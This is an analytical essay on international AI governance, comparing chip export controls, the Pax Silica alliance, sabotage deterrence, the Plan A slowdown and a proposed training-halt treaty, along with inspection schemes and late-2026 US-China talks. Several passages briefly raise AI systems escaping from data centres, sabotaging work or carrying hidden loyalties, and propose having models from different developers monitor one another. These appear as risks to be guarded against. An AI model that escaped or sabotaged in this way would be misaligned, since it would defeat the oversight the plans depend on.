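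Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they build up a domestic supply, although he thinks they are probably many years behind. Washington can gain less by withholding American chips as Chinese companies come to want them less. But a coalition may need only a few years if AI automates most research before 2030.

### Pax Silica

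The United States cannot enforce these controls alone, because chips and the machines that make them pass through other countries. In 2025 it started Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members get access to shared AI investments.

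A draft State Department letter from August 2026 would make partners choose between the American and Chinese camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it reads. The letter was meant for the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. China had launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July. Only Kazakhstan, an important source of critical minerals, belonged to both groups.

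Pax Silica could make an American-led project easier to set up, because its members Japan, South Korea and Australia are also among Forethought's proposed founders. But its members have not agreed to build AI together or to close any programme of their own. Making them choose sides is risky, since cheap Chinese open models appeal to countries that can't afford American ones. A country that chose China might also become a new route for smuggled chips.

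### Whether an alliance built to win creates the race

In 2024 Amodei proposed chip controls as part of a broader "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually it would be in its rivals' interest to stop competing.

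The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that such an alliance would create the race it hoped to win, because China would almost certainly adopt the same strategy. Both sides would then neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but he argues that if nobody can control AGI, everyone loses as soon as anyone builds it.

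This argument depends on Tegmark's prediction that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In the race model, a large enough lead lets the winner take full precautions. If Tegmark is right, an extra year or two would not be enough time to take them, and the coalition would gain nothing by finishing first. If it would be enough, a longer lead would be valuable, and chip controls would be a reasonable way to get it.

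One commenter on the essay replied that the main disagreement is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely if nobody acts to prevent it. But a dictator could use AGI to stay in power only if it obeyed orders, so the fear of authoritarian rule is a good reason to race only if somebody can solve the control problem in time.

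Amodei's position had also changed by September 2026, when he wanted democracies to slow down and seek an agreement with China that both sides could verify. A coalition that restricted chips and then slowed down would avoid much of what Tegmark criticised. China might hurry anyway, because it could not easily tell whether the coalition had slowed down or was hiding its progress.

Tegmark proposes that each country adopt AI safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could freely develop "tool AI", which people can control. They could release AGI only after showing that its risk was below a numerical limit, much as jet engine makers must. The United States and China could later harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them. This plan could begin without a treaty, but it wouldn't restrain a government that believed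 it could control AGI and feared that its rival would build it first.

### Paying the outsider to stop

MacAskill's plan also offers rewards, mainly the 10 per cent of shares set aside for countries "in good standing", meaning those that do no unapproved frontier training. This is a good deal for most countries, since they could not build frontier AI anyway.

China would give up much more. It has about 17 per cent of the world's population, so if the project divided those shares by population, China would get 1.7 per cent of the equity.

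The race model gives a rough idea of what the coalition would have to offer to persuade China not to race. Suppose China has a one in five chance of winning a race, and the winner has an even chance of avoiding disaster. If China considers an American success as bad as a disaster, racing is worth a tenth of what it would gain by building AGI safely itself, so the coalition would have to offer at least that much. If China had an even chance of winning, the minimum offer would rise to a quarter.

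If China's enmity were only 0.5, racing would be worth 0.3 to it, while stopping would be worth 0.5 even without a payment, provided the coalition then took full precautions. Assurances that reduce China's fear of an American success could therefore do more to persuade it to stop than a share of the profits. But China would have to trust those assurances after giving up its own programme, when it had little left to bargain with, and it would know that the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 despite its wartime promises.

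Each side would also need to see what the other was doing. If the coalition could not check whether China had stopped training, China could take the benefits and continue in secret. China would want evidence that the coalition was using its extra time for safety work and not to build a weapon.

### Threatening sabotage

If rewards fail, a threat might work. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state saw that a rival's AI project would soon give the rival a decisive advantage, it would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to get that far ahead. China could make the same threat against the coalition's project.

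Deterrence requires states to recognise when to act. A missile launch is a fairly clear signal, but *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the sign of dangerous AI would be a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing. Nuclear deterrence would work much less well if it depended on experts reaching a consensus.

Satellites can find a new data centre, but they can't detect a better algorithm inside an old one. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less to go on, so it might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

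Sabotage may also gain little time. As with kill switches, destroying half of a rival's chips would delay it by only three to four months. The rival would keep its algorithms and probably copies of its models, and it would have a strong reason to retaliate.

A multi-state version would give several countries the ability to deter, which would make both detection and mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose each country, independently of the others, has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm. With three countries instead of one, the chance that at least one notices in time rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years rises from 18 to 45 per cent. If the countries shared evidence and decided together, they would have fewer false alarms but respond more slowly.

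### A slowdown or a halt

If each side could inspect the other, they could agree on limits instead of threatening each other. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes how the United States and China might do this. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips by sending inspectors to the few companies that design and make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each country could send auditors.

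Existing companies would still train the models. In the early 2030s the two governments would raise a ceiling on capabilities together, at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems would then work on alignment under heavy guard. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

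*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress much earlier. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later admit other countries. The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a globally monitored development project and years of demonstrated success in alignment research.

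| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Several companies, under a shared ceiling that rises | None until the halt ends |
| Research on better AI | Developers publish it | Mostly banned |
| Chips outside monitored sites | About 1.5 per cent might escape detection | No group larger than 16 H100s |
| Joint project | None | Perhaps, as a condition for ending the halt |
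| If a country breaks the deal | Its rival can destroy data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage |

The treaty bans research because a ceiling on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the treaty's limit would achieve what takes 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP today, about twelve times the compute used for GPT-4. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but its open research makes this harder.

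The two plans also differ in how much weight they give to the risk of hidden chips. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 per cent would be 30,000. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a day. Sixteen of them would need about five years for the same run. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not just their share of the total.

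Under Plan A, a secret project with so few chips would have to compete with open projects that kept improving. The AI Futures Project calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a halt, the open projects would stop improving, so a secret project could catch up more easily. A long halt therefore needs stricter inspections than a slowdown, although it also gives a secret project fewer new ideas to copy.

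Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months. A pause by both countries might gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up. If both paused, a middle-power project would be the outsider, and the United States and China would have the same reason to stop it.

### Why Plan A keeps several developers

A single project would be easier to inspect, but Plan A would let several companies in several countries reach about the same level of AI capability. Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, that the alternative is a monopoly or oligopoly in which a few company heads or one president control armies of AI experts. Competing companies whose methods are published would find it harder to hide a political bias or a secret loyalty in their models.

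Having several developers could also help with safety. Plan A would have AI systems from different companies and countries monitor one another for signs of sabotage or escape. If a single project had trained every system, those doing the monitoring might have the same flaws as those they monitored.

Forethought's international plan would create one dominant project, but Forethought has also published an argument against centralisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says it is very unclear whether merging Western projects would be good. Its best guess is that the concentration of power would do more harm than good.

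Open research would also reduce the need for secrecy. A joint project has to protect its algorithms because outsiders could use them to catch up, whereas Plan A is meant to let other developers catch up. Plan A would still need tight security around the data centres to stop AI systems from escaping.

But if the deal broke down, several nearly equal developers would have almost no lead, and so little time for precautions. In the race model, more competitors also make a disaster more likely. The developers would also have far more chips than before the deal. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's newer data centres, either with kill switches or by having each country build where its rival could strike. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that a strike would not hit either country's own territory.

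Letting China catch up is also the plan's greatest political weakness. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to win over Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. But China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Verification can show whether both sides are keeping a deal, but they would still have to agree on its terms.

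Kokotajlo argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Much of China's progress depends on American progress, he argues, so slowing American companies would slow China too. The two countries would not need to agree on everything at once. But if China kept up its present pace, the United States would lose its lead before it got a deal. The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

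### What inspectors would have to check

To enforce a training limit, inspectors must know where the chips are and what they are being used for. About 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to the 80,000 Hours interview. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply records, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports.

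Inspectors would then have to distinguish chips that run existing models from chips that train new ones. They could use security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices or both. Using both would keep a single flaw from hiding a violation. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, because remote checks are not yet reliable enough. That access could expose the secrets a joint project tries to protect.

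Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the smaller training runs that the treaty allows. These measures would not reliably catch a few people working on an idea with pen and paper.

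The equipment seems affordable. According to the interview, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to its cost. For the data centres in Leicht's plan, this addition would be roughly $0.3–3 billion, much less than the likely cost of level 5 security.

Time is a bigger problem. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so work that began in January 2027 would finish in 2028 or 2029. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI research to be fully automated, so the equipment might come too late. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also lists unfinished tasks, such as developing equipment that would let existing data centres run models but not train them. Governments could develop this equipment before they agreed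 on any limits.

### Talks in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety, but not inspections of this kind. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

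The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said one commitment was that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

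EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the United States and China to coordinate on safety. It is easier for the country that is behind to take Xi's position, since shared limits would stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could strain relations. The curbs could also help in negotiations, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. That would work only if Beijing believed the offer and Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

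Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the British presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

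The compact would not limit training runs or count chips, so it would not by itself stop a race. That might make it easier to accept, although Trump's opposition to global rules could block even these aims.
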